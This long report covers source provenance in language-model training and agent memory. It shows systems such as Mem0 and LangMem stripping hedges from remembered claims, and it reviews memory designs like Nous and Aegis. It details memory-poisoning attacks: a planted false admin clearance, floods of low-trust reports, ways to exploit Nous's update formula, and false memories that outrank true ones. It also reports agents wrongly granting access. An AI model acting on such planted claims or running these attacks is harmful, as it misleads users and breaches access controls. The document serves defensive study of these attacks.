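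If a document stays in the training data, the developer can add its source to the text. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li tried this in 2024 with invented biographies. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, their models stored only about a twentieth as much of the useful information as they otherwise would have. Adding a marker similar to a web domain to the start of each useful document raised that to about half, even though the models were not told that the marker identified useful documents.

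Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested more directly whether a model can learn to rely on a label, in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023). They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless strings and wrote definitions saying which string stood for whom. Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings. The first stage of training also included questions and answers about the people. These answers agreed with the definitions that had one tag but not with those that had the other.

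In the second stage, the model saw only new definitions, all of them correct, and each carried one of the tags. It then answered questions about the new strings more accurately when the definition had carried the tag that was reliable before. So the model had learned more from definitions with that tag, although nothing in the second stage showed that the tag was more reliable. The effect tended to be larger in bigger models.

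Written warnings did little to stop models from learning false claims in *Negation Neglect* (2026). Harry Mayne and colleagues fine-tuned models on documents that told a false story, such as Ed Sheeran winning the Olympic 100 metres, and repeatedly said that it was false. With a large Qwen3.5 model, this raised the average rate at which answers treated such claims as true from 2.5 to 88.6 percent, compared with 92.4 percent for documents without any warning. Labelling a story as fiction also failed. Putting the denial inside the claim itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", largely worked.

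When the researchers gave the models the same documents along with the question, the models identified the story as false. A disclaimer can therefore protect a search system that retrieves it with the passage, but fail to protect a system that trains on the page. This evidence suggests that even a bixonimania preprint with a warning in every paragraph could have taught a model that the disease was real.

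The two experiments seem to conflict, but they trained the models differently. Krasheninnikov's model could predict the answers in the first stage better by using the tags. Mayne's models had to predict the text of the false story whether or not a warning accompanied it, and nothing in that training penalised them for believing it. This difference is a plausible but unproven explanation for the apparent conflict. If it is right, developers who want source labels to work in training will have to include examples in which ignoring the label leads to wrong answers.

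Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues (2024) trained models to associate each document's identifier with its contents and then to cite the identifier when answering. This recovers some information about where a model learned something in training, but the model generates the identifier itself, as it does other citations, and may name the wrong document.

### When another AI system wrote the source

In March 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrongly said that Google had shut down its own chatbot, Bard. James Vincent of The Verge traced the claim to a joke on the forum Hacker News. Bard had cited the joke, a tweet showed Bard's answer, and Bing cited a news article about the tweet. A source label on Bing's answer would have pointed only to the news site, so a reader would need the full chain to find the joke.

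Some AI-written sources are now much larger. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written mainly by its model Grok, in October 2025. When The Guardian asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 more than a dozen questions in January 2026, the answers cited Grokipedia nine times. One answer made stronger claims about the Iranian government's ties to a telephone company than Wikipedia did. GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia on obscure subjects but not when the newspaper asked directly about well-known falsehoods, such as those about HIV. Alyukov and colleagues found a similar pattern with Pravda.

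GPT-5.2 named Grokipedia, so a reader who knew what Grokipedia was could discount the claim. But the name doesn't show what Grok had read, and both models may have learned the claim from the same web page. The record needs to show that a model wrote the Grokipedia page and, where possible, what sources the model used.

Publishers sometimes label AI-generated text. *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) is an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. Its summary of the bixonimania case ends with the words "AI generated", and the page carries a warning not to report its contents as the OECD's official view. The summary correctly describes the disease as fictitious. But a system that fetched only the summary's first sentence and recorded the source as "oecd.org" would lose both notices and attribute a language model's sentence to the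 OECD.

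## Mem0 and LangMem: how summarised memories turn hearsay into fact

An agent can also drop a claim's source when it writes the claim into its own memory. Mem0 and LangMem are software packages that give agents long-term memory by condensing conversations into short facts.

### From a remark to a stored fact

Suppose the print shop's owner types, "I heard Calder bought Northfield last week. Anyway, can you reorder the A4?" *Agent Zero Memory*, in its review of rival systems, describes how Mem0 handles such a message in two steps. A language model first extracts whatever seems worth keeping from the message and the assistant's reply, perhaps "Calder Group bought Northfield Paper last week". Mem0 then looks for similar memories and calls a model again to choose whether to add the new fact, use it to update an old one, or delete something. If the store already contained "Northfield Paper is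 independent", the new line might overwrite it, and Mem0 would keep no history of the old version. In later sessions, the new line would look like any other fact.

Memory systems can easily lose the words "I heard" in the first step. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) notes that developers tune these systems for short text, speed and good search results, all of which favour dropping words that don't help answer a question. It cites Alex Kwon's analysis of a blind-labelled collection of memories. In that collection, 55 percent of the memories from conversational hearsay had lost the claim's standing, such as whether anyone had confirmed it, compared with 7 percent of those from business email. An unmodified copy of Mem0 had the same problem.

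### Planting a false clearance

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon, an independent researcher, studied what agents do with such memories. In the main experiment, an agent controls access to files and can grant, deny or escalate requests. Clearances rise from viewer to editor, admin and then owner. Alice is only a viewer, but a user mentions in passing that she became an admin last week. The memory system stores this false claim, and in a later session the agent uses the stored memory to decide on five requests from Alice.

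Mem0 and LangMem rewrote all the planted notes as plain statements, such as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026". Five language models given Mem0's version all granted access to everything an admin could open, so 72 percent of their decisions were unauthorised grants. A third store kept each message word for word and labelled it with the speaker.

These counts are weaker evidence about hedging than they seem. Kwon describes the planted notes as hedged, but none of the five versions contains a word such as "probably" or "reportedly". The scoring program counted a memory as laundered if it stated the clearance without a word like "said", "noted" or "user:". The word-for-word store put "user:" in front of every message, so it was certain to pass. The products did clearly lose the record that a user had made the claim, but how often depended on which model did the rewriting. When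 Mem0 used GPT-4o-mini instead of Claude Sonnet 4.6, it dropped the speaker in only two of five cases.

### Crossing the source with the wording

Kwon tested which missing words mattered by writing different versions of the false memory directly into the agent's input, bypassing the memory products. The table gives the share of 72 requests that each model wrongly granted. A model that treats Alice as an admin wrongly grants 0.81 of them.

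| Memory | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen-2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat claim, no source | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Flat claim, "a user states" | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Flat claim, forged "system of record" | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| "Probably" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
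| Hedged, "a user thinks" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The models acted on flat claims almost regardless of the stated source, and mostly held back when the claim was hedged. Only Haiku gave much less weight to a flat claim when it came from a user. Some hedges failed, though. With "reportedly", four models granted requests as often as with a flat claim, and Llama nearly as often (0.68). The effect of "I heard" varied by model, from preventing every wrong grant with Sonnet to preventing none with Llama.

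The agents' stated reasons suggest two different causes. When GPT-4o-mini and Llama acted on "reportedly", they restated the claim without the word and never mentioned doubt. Sonnet noted in 18 of 19 grants that the clearance was unverified, but granted the request anyway. If those explanations are accurate, which isn't certain, Sonnet's credence may have been reasonable and its threshold for acting too low. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, wrongly granted only 5 percent of requests when the memory was worded as hearsay, so better models may be less prone to both mistakes.

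Kwon repeated the test with an agent that approves spending based on an inflated budget figure. Again the stated source made no difference, but hedges helped less. "Probably" had no effect on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen, while a note that nobody had reconciled the figure cut wrong approvals to 5 percent or less in every model. In another test, Alice was an admin but the memory falsely listed her as a viewer. Three models refused legitimate requests every time, so the earlier errors were not just due to a tendency to say yes.

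This seems to conflict with Schuster and colleagues' finding that models give more weight to government sources than to social media users. But their models had to choose between two contradictory claims, so even a small preference could affect the answer. Kwon's agents had one claim and nothing to compare it with. They also had little reason to give extra weight to the words "system of record", since whoever planted the claim could have typed them. Their mistake was to trust the claim even without those words. A source label can protect an agent only if the software records it from the channel the claim arrived through, where the person making the claim can't change it.

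### A true remark that goes out of date

The same harm can occur without an attacker. Kwon wrote conversations in which somebody truthfully mentions Alice's promotion and the talk then moves on to other things. In some, a speaker later says that Alice has lost the role. Mem0 and LangMem both updated their memories, and Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted none of 16 requests. In the other conversations, Alice lost the role in a session that the agent never saw. Sonnet then wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0's memory and 75% with LangMem's.

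Keeping the original wording wouldn't have prevented this, because the remark was true when somebody made it and the store couldn't detect the change. A date would have been more useful. Mem0's memory included "around June 19, 2026", which at least lets an agent see how old the claim is. LangMem's used "last week", which is no longer accurate a week later.

### Tags, warnings and a second source

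An obvious repair is to tag a memory "unverified". With Mem0, this lowered wrong grants of access from 72 percent to between 28 and 52 percent, depending on the model. With LangMem, the rate with the tag was between 20 and 54 percent. In a separate version of the access task, the tag had no effect on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen. Kwon attributes this to the tag leaving the confident sentence beside it unchanged, whereas "Alice is probably an admin" makes the doubt part of the claim.

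The tag can also make a model escalate needlessly when the memory is right. Haiku escalated 74 percent of the requests it could have decided correctly, while Qwen escalated none.

Kwon also told the agents that the memory was unreliable and that they should escalate any decision that depended on it. Wrong grants in the access task fell to zero, but the agents also escalated every request when the memory was correct. They were following the instruction and had no other information about Alice's clearance.

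When Kwon gave three models an authoritative staff directory to check the memory against, they decided every request correctly without escalating any. However, the directory was always right, which real directories aren't. For this check to work in practice, the directory would also have to be independent of the memory.

Kwon also got better results by telling the model that writes the memories to keep any hedge or attribution and never to turn a tentative claim into a settled fact. This time the test included real hearsay, and wrong grants fell from 45 to 10 percent. Agents still acted on statements that people had made with confidence. But preserving a tentative remark helps only if the model that later reads it notices how tentative it is. Without an "unverified" tag, four of the five models granted as many requests from the word-for-word store as from Mem0's rewritten memories, while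 Sonnet granted fewer.

All these results come from one author's hand-built scenarios, often with only a few dozen requests, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. The results can't be used to estimate how often real agents make such mistakes. Kwon also decided in advance that granting access based on a remembered clearance was wrong, though a company could choose to allow it.

### How people lose track of a source

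Designers of agent memory often borrow from research on human memory. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out a framework for how people work out where a memory came from. Johnson and Mitchell's encyclopedia entry of the same name explains that a memory typically has no label stating its origin, so people infer the origin from what the memory is like. Vivid sights and sounds suggest that they saw something happen, while traces of deliberate thinking suggest that they imagined it. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers a news story as sound without pictures and so attributes it to the radio.

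After hearing that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher, people often remember hearing that he broke it, even though it may not have broken. A language model that writes memories can make a similar mistake by storing its own inference as something the user said.

Unlike people, software can label every memory with its source. But consolidation creates a problem that people don't have, because it rewrites all memories in the same plain style and removes the clues to their origin. Language models may also depend on such clues. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether six models could tell words they had generated from words they had received. They recognised their own words almost perfectly when the task demanded little memory, but after a delay in the conversation, they did slightly better with the words they had received.

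In the sleeper effect, a message becomes more persuasive later, once people no longer connect it with a reason to doubt it. Carl Hovland and colleagues first described the effect during the Second World War, when an army film influenced soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) applies the idea to agents that keep false content in memory without a reliable record of its source.

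In people, the average effect is weaker than this comparison suggests. Kumkale and Albarracín's *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004) combined 72 data sets. Agreement with a message rose over time by 0.08 standard deviations among people given a reason to doubt it, but it rose by the same amount among people who had never seen the message. Agreement fell by 0.21 standard deviations among people given a reason to trust the message. The difference between trusted and distrusted messages therefore shrank mainly because the trusted ones lost influence. Distrusted messages were more likely to gain influence if they were strong, if people were able and motivated to think about them, and if the reason for doubt came after the message.

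In Hovland's later experiments, people could often still name the untrustworthy source when asked. He and Walter Weiss concluded that people remembered the source but no longer connected it with the message. An agent could have the same problem if it stores provenance in a separate table and doesn't check it before answering. In one 1953 experiment, researchers reminded some participants of the source just before the later test. Those participants agreed with the message somewhat less than before, and the others somewhat more, although both changes could have been due to chance. *Source memory for advertisements* likewise found that labelling a statement as advertising strongly lowered its credibility at first but had much less effect later.

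### Memories that keep their evidence

*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MemIR, a memory system based on source monitoring. MemIR stores three separate types of record: word-for-word passages, search cues such as names and dates, and claims written by a language model. Only claims count as facts, and every claim must link to at least one passage. If a search matches a passage or a cue, the system returns the linked claims with their evidence and discards any match that has no linked claim.

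In one of the paper's examples, a search finds a plan for 3 pm and a later change to 4 pm. MemIR gives the model both claims with their sources and marks the later one as direct evidence, and the model correctly answers 4 pm. On BEAM-100K, a benchmark of long conversations, MemIR averaged 48.3 points, compared with 40.7 for the next best system. Its score for resolving contradictions was 32.3, against 20.6. On another benchmark, several older systems did better than MemIR on questions that require combining facts.

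Neither benchmark tests what happens when a remembered claim is false. MemIR's rule also requires only that a claim link to a passage, not that it be as cautious as the passage. "Calder owns Northfield" could link to the owner's "I heard Calder bought Northfield" and still count as a fact. MemIR stores no credence that might show the difference.

*Agent Zero Memory* gives a confidence, and its provenance records cover each item's type of origin, creation time and evidence. Its "citation lock" lets the system cite only items it opened while preparing the answer. If those items don't support every claim in the answer, the system must abstain. It also builds part of its memory directly from the user's notes, without using a model to extract facts from them.

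The developers argue that the lock makes fabrication structurally impossible. Software can block citations to items the system never opened, but a model still has to judge whether an opened item supports the claim. The citation audits of 2025 and 2026 found that models often cite pages that don't support their claims.

The confidence is less developed than the provenance. The system searches three memories, each of which returns an answer and a confidence, and then merges the results. All three can derive from the same conversation, so if the merge treats their agreement as corroboration, it may count one remark three times. The developers have also left calibrating the confidence for later. The whole system scored 95.6 percent on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about past conversations, but the developers haven't tested how much the provenance contributed.

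Zep (2026), a company that sells agent memory, says its product links each fact to all the messages and documents it came from, and stores those sources unchanged. In its example, "Patient has a penicillin allergy" comes from a clinic's records, a laboratory report and the patient's message. A developer can require that at least one of a fact's sources, or all of them, be verified. An unverified allergy should still block a prescription, but a hospital should want every source verified before it relies on a record of consent. Nous and Aegis use provenance to limit belief or ranking, while TMA-NM and PPMF use it to determine what a memory may authorise.

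If a user deletes the patient's message, Zep keeps the allergy on record because two other sources support it, and removes any fact that only this message supported. But if a later message overturned a fact, deleting the later message doesn't restore the fact, as it would in Doyle's truth maintenance system.

Kwon also tested Zep, using claims about twelve people. When a message said that someone was "probably an admin", Zep never stored this as a plain fact. But it turned "rumor has it" into a plain statement in 11 of 12 cases, and dropped the speaker from the wording of all 12 attributed claims. Zep preserved the provenance by keeping the original messages, so an agent could have followed the link and found the word "rumor". An agent that read only the stored fact would have had no reason to check, because the wording no longer showed that the claim was a rumor.

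### Support counts that disappeared in a merge

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that IBM uses in its products. After each task, a language model writes one to three short lessons for the agent. It later merges lessons that mean the same thing into guidelines, each with a support count, the number of lessons merged into it. For DeepSeek-V3.2, 290 lessons became 191 guidelines, 144 of which came from just one lesson each.

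The system uses these records to choose which guidelines to show the agent. One weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, completed 39.9 percent of test tasks without guidelines and 51.2 percent with all 199 of its own guidelines. It completed 55.4 percent with about 29 guidelines, chosen by their support counts and by how closely their original tasks resembled the current one.

Before release, the team found that merging had damaged the counts in two ways. An early version rebuilt each guideline's record from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped all others, including the support count and a tag that another team needed. A later version counted a lesson twice if the model listed it twice in the same merge. The software now checks that the support counts add up to the original number of lessons, and keeps any lesson the model leaves out.

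A bad guideline can look good even when the count of lessons supporting it is accurate. One guideline with many supporting lessons was to keep requesting pages of a list until a page contained fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the service returned five items at a time, so the agent stopped after the first page. The same model had run the tasks, written the lessons and merged them, so the lessons weren't independent and could easily share a mistake. The team reworded the guideline by hand, and the agent's completion rate on hard tasks rose from 66.7 to 73.0 percent. Jayaram and colleagues now think the most important thing their system lacks is a signal of whether a guideline is correct or current.

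## Nous and Aegis: letting provenance limit belief or ranking

A support count records how often a lesson came up, but not how likely it is to be true. Some agent memory systems from 2026 also estimate that likelihood. Nous uses provenance to limit how far a report can change the estimate, while Aegis uses it to help choose which memories the agent reads. The papers on both systems also report measurements of the harm these limits do when an untrusted source is right.

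### Memories that store probabilities

*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BeliefMem, which stores several possible conclusions about the same thing, each with its own probability. If an online service fails to respond, an ordinary memory might store "the service is down", and the agent would never try it again. BeliefMem can also store "the service is limiting requests for now", which gives the agent a reason to retry.

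When a new observation supports a stored conclusion, its probability p rises to

1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), but never above 0.99

where d is the strength of the observation, as estimated by a language model. This is the formula MYCIN used to combine two favourable certainty factors, and it has the same weakness. Suppose the newsletter's story about Calder enters memory at 0.7 and the model rates every copy at 0.7. The second copy raises the probability to 0.91, the third to 0.973, and the fourth takes it to the limit of 0.99. If any source then names a different buyer, BeliefMem cuts the probability for Calder to 0.25.

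BeliefMem records which lines of a conversation support each conclusion, but its formulas have no term for the speaker. It also gives every new conclusion a starting confidence between 0.7 and 0.9, so a rumour that the model rates at 0.3 enters at 0.7. Liao and colleagues say these numbers are confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities, so the print shop couldn't compare them with its payment threshold of 0.952.

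BeliefMem's probabilities seem to help an agent choose between conclusions. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the agent completed 59.9 percent of tasks with BeliefMem and 51.8 percent when it saw the same conclusions without their probabilities. Liao and colleagues also planted 102 false conclusions, then supplied a mixture of correct and misleading observations. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many of the false conclusions as a memory with one conclusion per item. This test didn't vary how reliable the sources of the observations were.

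Other systems include the source in a single score. *MMA* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives each retrieved memory a weighted average of three numbers: a preset trust level for its source, a freshness value that halves at fixed intervals, and its agreement with similar memories. With equal weights, a new newsletter story (source 0.5, freshness 1, agreement 0.9) scores 0.8, and so does an older entry from the company register (1, 0.5 and 0.9). The agent can't tell from the 0.8 whether to look for a better source or a newer one. But MMA calculates the score when it retrieves the memory, so a developer who stops trusting the newsletter can lower its trust level and change every later score for its stories.

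The agreement term is riskier. It averages the scores of neighbouring memories, weighted by text similarity, so copies of a story support one another. It is supposed to penalise contradictions, but "Calder bought Northfield" and "Calder did not buy Northfield" are similar texts, so a denial could easily raise the claim's score. *PISA* (2025) has a related problem. It adds recency, source quality and the number of supporting records, then deactivates every conflicting record except the one with the highest total. Its formula doesn't cap the number of supporting records, so enough copies will outweigh any difference in source quality.

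The tests of MMA don't show how much the source term contributes. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, the full system answered 72.3 percent correctly, compared with 77.4 percent for the system it was built on. Without the agreement term, it gave 298 wrong answers to the older system's 317, but its accuracy was still slightly lower, at 75.9 percent. On FEVER, where all the evidence comes from Wikipedia, leaving out the source term made almost no difference.

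Lu and colleagues also built a test in which a usually unreliable speaker is right and has a photograph to prove it. MMA gave the answer the photograph supported in 41 percent of these cases, apparently 7 out of 17, while the older system always answered "unknown". In cases where the answer couldn't be known, "unknown" was correct, so the older system got a perfect score of 1.00, while MMA scored −0.38 because it bet heavily on irrelevant pictures.

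### How Nous updates a belief

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) describes Nous, which stores a probability for every known value of an attribute, such as a company's owner, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Each new report has a reliability r, the probability that the source would report a value if that value were true. If there are n known values, Nous divides the remaining 1 − r equally among the other n − 1, so the probability of getting this report when some other value is true is (1 − r)/(n − 1).

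For the reported value, Bayes' rule then gives

new odds = old odds × r(n − 1)/(1 − r)

Suppose Northfield is either owned by Calder or independent, so n = 2. A report of the sale with a reliability of 0.8 then multiplies the odds that Calder owns Northfield by 0.8/0.2 = 4.

Nous also logs every update, with the probabilities before and after, the time and the text of the evidence. This log resembles Skyrms's diary, but the published list of fields doesn't include the source. Provenance affects the belief when the report arrives, but Nous may not keep the link it needs for a retraction. If the newsletter withdrew its story, the assistant could reverse the update by dividing the odds by 4, but without that link it would have to identify the right entry from the text alone.

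### Why keeping the newest value did as well

Singh tested the update on 385 questions from three LoCoMo conversations. When a language model marked the answers, Nous scored 69.6 with its sophisticated update and 72.5 with a simple rule that replaced each old value with the newest one. A stricter measure, based on matching words, gave 36.8 and 36.3, so the sophisticated update brought no useful improvement on either measure.

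People in these conversations mostly state a fact once, or restate it because it has changed, so the newest value is usually right. The software also gave every report the same reliability, so a guess counted as much as a confirmed fact. In a simulation with contradictory reports, the Bayesian update scored 67.1 with a fixed reliability, while keeping the newest value scored 73.5. When the reliability assigned to each report matched its source, the update scored 100 and keeping the newest value scored 74.3.

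This is hard to reconcile with BeliefMem's results on the same benchmark. When Liao and colleagues kept only the most likely conclusion for each attribute, BeliefMem's score fell from 42.4 to 22.6. But that is well below the 35.2 they measured for Mem0, which doesn't store probabilities either, so their change probably removed more than the uncertainty. Many LoCoMo questions ask about earlier dates or for a list of everything someone has done. In Singh's tests, removing the list of past values hurt performance more than removing the Bayesian update.

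Singh reports that Nous beat the memory system A-MEM by 39 points on LoCoMo's questions about time, but seems to have put A-MEM's scores under the wrong headings. Liao and colleagues list the same four scores in the same order under different headings. Using their headings would reduce the lead to about five points.

Singh had a language model estimate the missing reliability from each statement's wording. "Maybe" and "I think" lowered it, while "confirmed" and "definitely" raised it. Confident statements averaged 0.95 and hedged ones 0.23. The test used 60 short scenarios in which people made conflicting statements about something that could change.

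| Method | Confidence matches truth | Confidence is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Nous with estimated reliability | 100 | 0 |
| Keep the newest value | 67 | 42 |
| Keep the most frequent value | 46 | 50 |
| Language model reads every statement | 90 | 17 |

The score of 100 comes from four groups of scenarios in which confident speakers tended to be right because Singh wrote them that way. In the fifth group, the true statement was hedged and the false one was confident, and Nous got every scenario wrong. Its advantage over a language model that read all the statements appears to come from about five answers in 48. Still, the first column shows that the update can use reliability well when it has a signal that correlates with the truth. The update also depends on estimating reliability before consolidation, because consolidation often removes words such as "I heard".

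### Confident lies and the minimum rule

Anyone who writes a false claim can also call it confirmed. Singh wrote false claims such as "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified", and the model gave them an average reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged versions.

This criticism applies to any trust score based mainly on the content of a claim. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) proposes a trust score for agents that handle medical records. The score combines several signals and gives older memories less weight. Singh didn't attack that system, so the 0.96 shows only that a writer can manipulate one estimator.

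Nous therefore sets

r = the lower of the channel's trust level and the reliability suggested by the wording

A confidently worded web page has a reliability of 0.2 if the web channel has a trust level of 0.2. If the shop's owner has a trust level of 0.9 but says "I heard", which has a wording score of 0.25, the reliability is 0.25. Hedged wording can lower a report's reliability, but confident wording can't raise it above the channel's trust level.

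In the main attack, four trusted reports established a true value, and the attacker then sent up to 50 false reports through a channel with a trust level of 0.2. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded across 400 simulated trials for each number of false reports.

| Method | 1 false report | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the newest value | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Keep the most frequent value | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
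| Trust based on wording | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Nous with the minimum rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When Singh gave the false reports the same trust as the true ones, the attack again succeeded every time. The protection therefore came from the trust level, not from Bayes' rule.

### When a report counts against its own claim

The protection works partly because, oddly, Nous counts a report with low enough reliability as evidence against its own claim. A report favours its claim only if r(n − 1)/(1 − r) > 1, which simplifies to r > 1/n. With two values the threshold is 0.5, so any report with a lower reliability raises Nous's belief in the opposite value.

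| Reliability of the report | 2 possible values | 5 possible values | 10 possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | odds × 0.25 | odds × 1 | odds × 2.25 |
| 0.3 | × 0.43 | × 1.71 | × 3.86 |
| 0.5 | × 1 | × 4 | × 9 |
| 0.9 | × 9 | × 36 | × 81 |

With two values and a trust level of 0.2, each false report in the flood divides the odds of the false value by four, so the attack strengthens the true belief. Singh doesn't derive this threshold, but reports that the defence holds at trust levels up to 0.5 and fails above about 0.55. Those figures fit the two-valued case well. Assuming even odds beforehand, four trusted reports with a reliability of 0.9 give the true value odds of 6,561 to 1. Fifty false reports at 0.5 leave those odds unchanged, while fifty at 0.55 multiply the odds of the false value by almost 23,000, making it more likely than the true one.

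The paper describes its code as public but doesn't give an address for it. The software may handle low trust levels differently from the published formula, but if it follows the formula, an attacker could exploit it in at least two ways.

An attacker could argue for the opposite of what he wants the assistant to believe. Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.2 that Calder owns Northfield, and an attacker who wants it to pay Calder's invoice puts up four web pages denying that Calder is the owner. At a trust level of 0.2, each denial multiplies the odds that Calder owns Northfield by 4. The four pages raise those odds from 1:4 to 64:1, a credence of 0.985, and the assistant pays.

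He could also add more possible answers, because Nous adds any value it hasn't seen before to its list. If he invents eight other owners for Northfield, the list grows from two values to ten, and the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Each later web report of his preferred owner then multiplies that owner's odds by 2.25 instead of dividing them by 4. Eleven such reports would overturn a true belief held at 6,561 to 1.

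The formula handles honest hedging just as badly. If the shop's owner says "I think Calder bought Northfield" and the wording gets a reliability of 0.23, the assistant's credence in the sale drops from 0.2 to 0.07. A hesitant remark from someone who is usually right should raise that credence slightly.

A reliability of 0.2 on a two-valued question means that the source is wrong four times out of five, but an untrustworthy channel is seldom wrong that consistently. A developer could instead stop r from falling below 1/n, so that a distrusted report changes nothing. Fifty such reports would also change nothing, so the flood would still fail. But the assistant could then never learn anything from untrusted sources, however many independent ones agreed. Giving them a little weight would let it learn from them, but a flood would succeed again unless the system could recognise copies and count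 them once.

### Trusted tools and true corrections

The minimum rule also depends on the channel's label. Singh repeated the attack through a tool that the agent trusted but that had read the attacker's data. The attack's success rate returned to 100 percent when the false reports inherited the tool's high trust level, and to 0 when they kept the low level of their original source.

The paper describes this kind of origin propagation as a requirement but leaves the general problem of building it to future work. The research on TMA-NM includes proofs about laundering. A tool that summarises twenty web pages and a company database would have to track which sentence depends on which source. Giving the whole summary the lowest trust level among its inputs would be safe but discard much of what the database contributed.

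Low trust can also reduce accuracy when the untrusted source is right. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a trust level of 0.3, accuracy on the contradiction scenarios fell from 100 to 54 percent. It fell to 21 percent where there were many false reports and to 88 percent where conflicts were rare. The formula may have made the drop larger than necessary. On a two-valued question, a correction at 0.3 multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 0.43, so each true correction strengthens the mistaken belief.

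In these tests, Singh assigned the trust levels by hand. Some related systems learn them from results. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) describes an agent that consults other models and initially gives each a reliability of one half. This estimate rises when an answer is verified as right and falls when it is verified as wrong. The system estimates the reliability of the answer's content separately. *Σ-Mem* (2026) reports that a similar memory improved the choice among other agents as it received more feedback on their answers. The print shop could learn a trust level this way for the newsletter's reports of company sales, but an attacker's new website would have no record to learn from.

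### Aegis: provenance as part of the ranking

Nous sets how strongly a report is believed, whereas Aegis determines whether the agent sees it. Aegis is an open-source memory system from Quantify Labs. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026), by a researcher at the company, presents some unusually unflattering test results for Aegis.

Aegis labels each memory by the channel it came through. What the user says is "internal", while web pages, tool outputs and messages from other agents are "untrusted". A program that writes to the memory can give its content a lower trust level than its own, but never a higher one. Aegis also screens text for passwords, hidden instructions and similar dangers before storing it. Quantify Labs' *Aegis Memory*, the product's public description, lists four screening stages. The last uses a language model and is off by default.

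Karunanidhi tested Aegis on 120 questions from LongMemEval, each with about 250 conversational exchanges to search. For each question, a language model wrote three short exchanges that stated a false answer in ordinary language. In one, the assistant told a user who had 20 Spotify playlists that they had 15. These 360 false memories made up about 1.2 percent of the store, and accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300.

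The 1.2 percent figure understates how targeted the attack was. The attacker knew every question and reused its wording. Aegis gave the agent the 15 highest-ranked memories, and false ones filled three of those 15 places, or 20 percent. A false memory ranked first for every question. But the attacker did not refine the text based on what worked, so a more determined attacker could probably do more damage.

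Screening refused none of the 360. In another test, the same screening, with its language model switched on, had caught 83.2 percent of hidden instructions, with a false alarm rate of 3.5 percent on harmless sentences chosen to look suspicious. The paper's abstract pairs the 83.2 percent with a false alarm rate of 1.5 percent, but that rate belongs to the version without the language model. "You have 15 playlists" contains no instruction to catch, so a screener would need the correct number to detect the error.

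Provenance is also more useful than screening for cleaning up after an attack. *memorywire* (2026) compared seven ways of repairing a memory that contained 30 malicious entries, scoring each on how well it removed them, kept useful memories and prevented the malicious ones from returning. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64, while detectors that examine the content scored 0.036. However, deleting by source also removes any accurate memories from those sources.

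### The margin between too weak and too strong

Aegis ranks memories by a weighted sum that includes their similarity to the question and the trust level of their channel:

score = wₛ × similarity + wₜ × trust + smaller terms

Internal memories have a trust value of 0.7 and untrusted ones 0. If the smaller terms are equal, an internal memory outranks an untrusted one as long as the untrusted memory's lead in similarity is less than

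0.7 × wₜ/wₛ

With Aegis's shipped weights, wₜ = 0.15 and wₛ = 0.60, this margin is 0.105/0.60 = 0.175. The false memories were about 0.32 more similar to the questions than the true evidence was, so the trust term was too small to keep them from ranking higher. For example, if the true memory has a similarity of 0.50 and the false one 0.82, the true memory scores 0.300 + 0.105 = 0.405 and the false one scores 0.492.

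Karunanidhi then raised wₜ to 0.35 and lowered wₛ to 0.45, which increased the margin to 0.245/0.45 = 0.544. With these weights, the true memory in the example scores 0.470 and the false one 0.369.

| Same 120 questions | Accuracy | False memories among those retrieved | False memory ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.850 | 0% | 0% |
| Attack, no trust term | 0.300 | 20.0% | 100% |
| Attack, shipped weights | 0.317 | 20.0% | 87% |
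| Attack, corrected weights | 0.475 | 8.8% | 2% |

The shipped weights made no statistically detectable difference to accuracy (p = 0.80). The corrected weights raised accuracy, but it stayed far below its level before the attack.

### When the true evidence is untrusted

In that experiment, every item labelled untrusted was false, so the label alone was enough to identify it as false. Karunanidhi built two more collections to test whether the defence worked without this advantage.

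One gave the untrusted label to 18.7 percent of the harmless exchanges as well as to the false memories. The corrected weights still raised accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700. But none of those harmless exchanges contained an answer to a question, so suppressing them also removed distractions, which makes 0.700 close to a best case.

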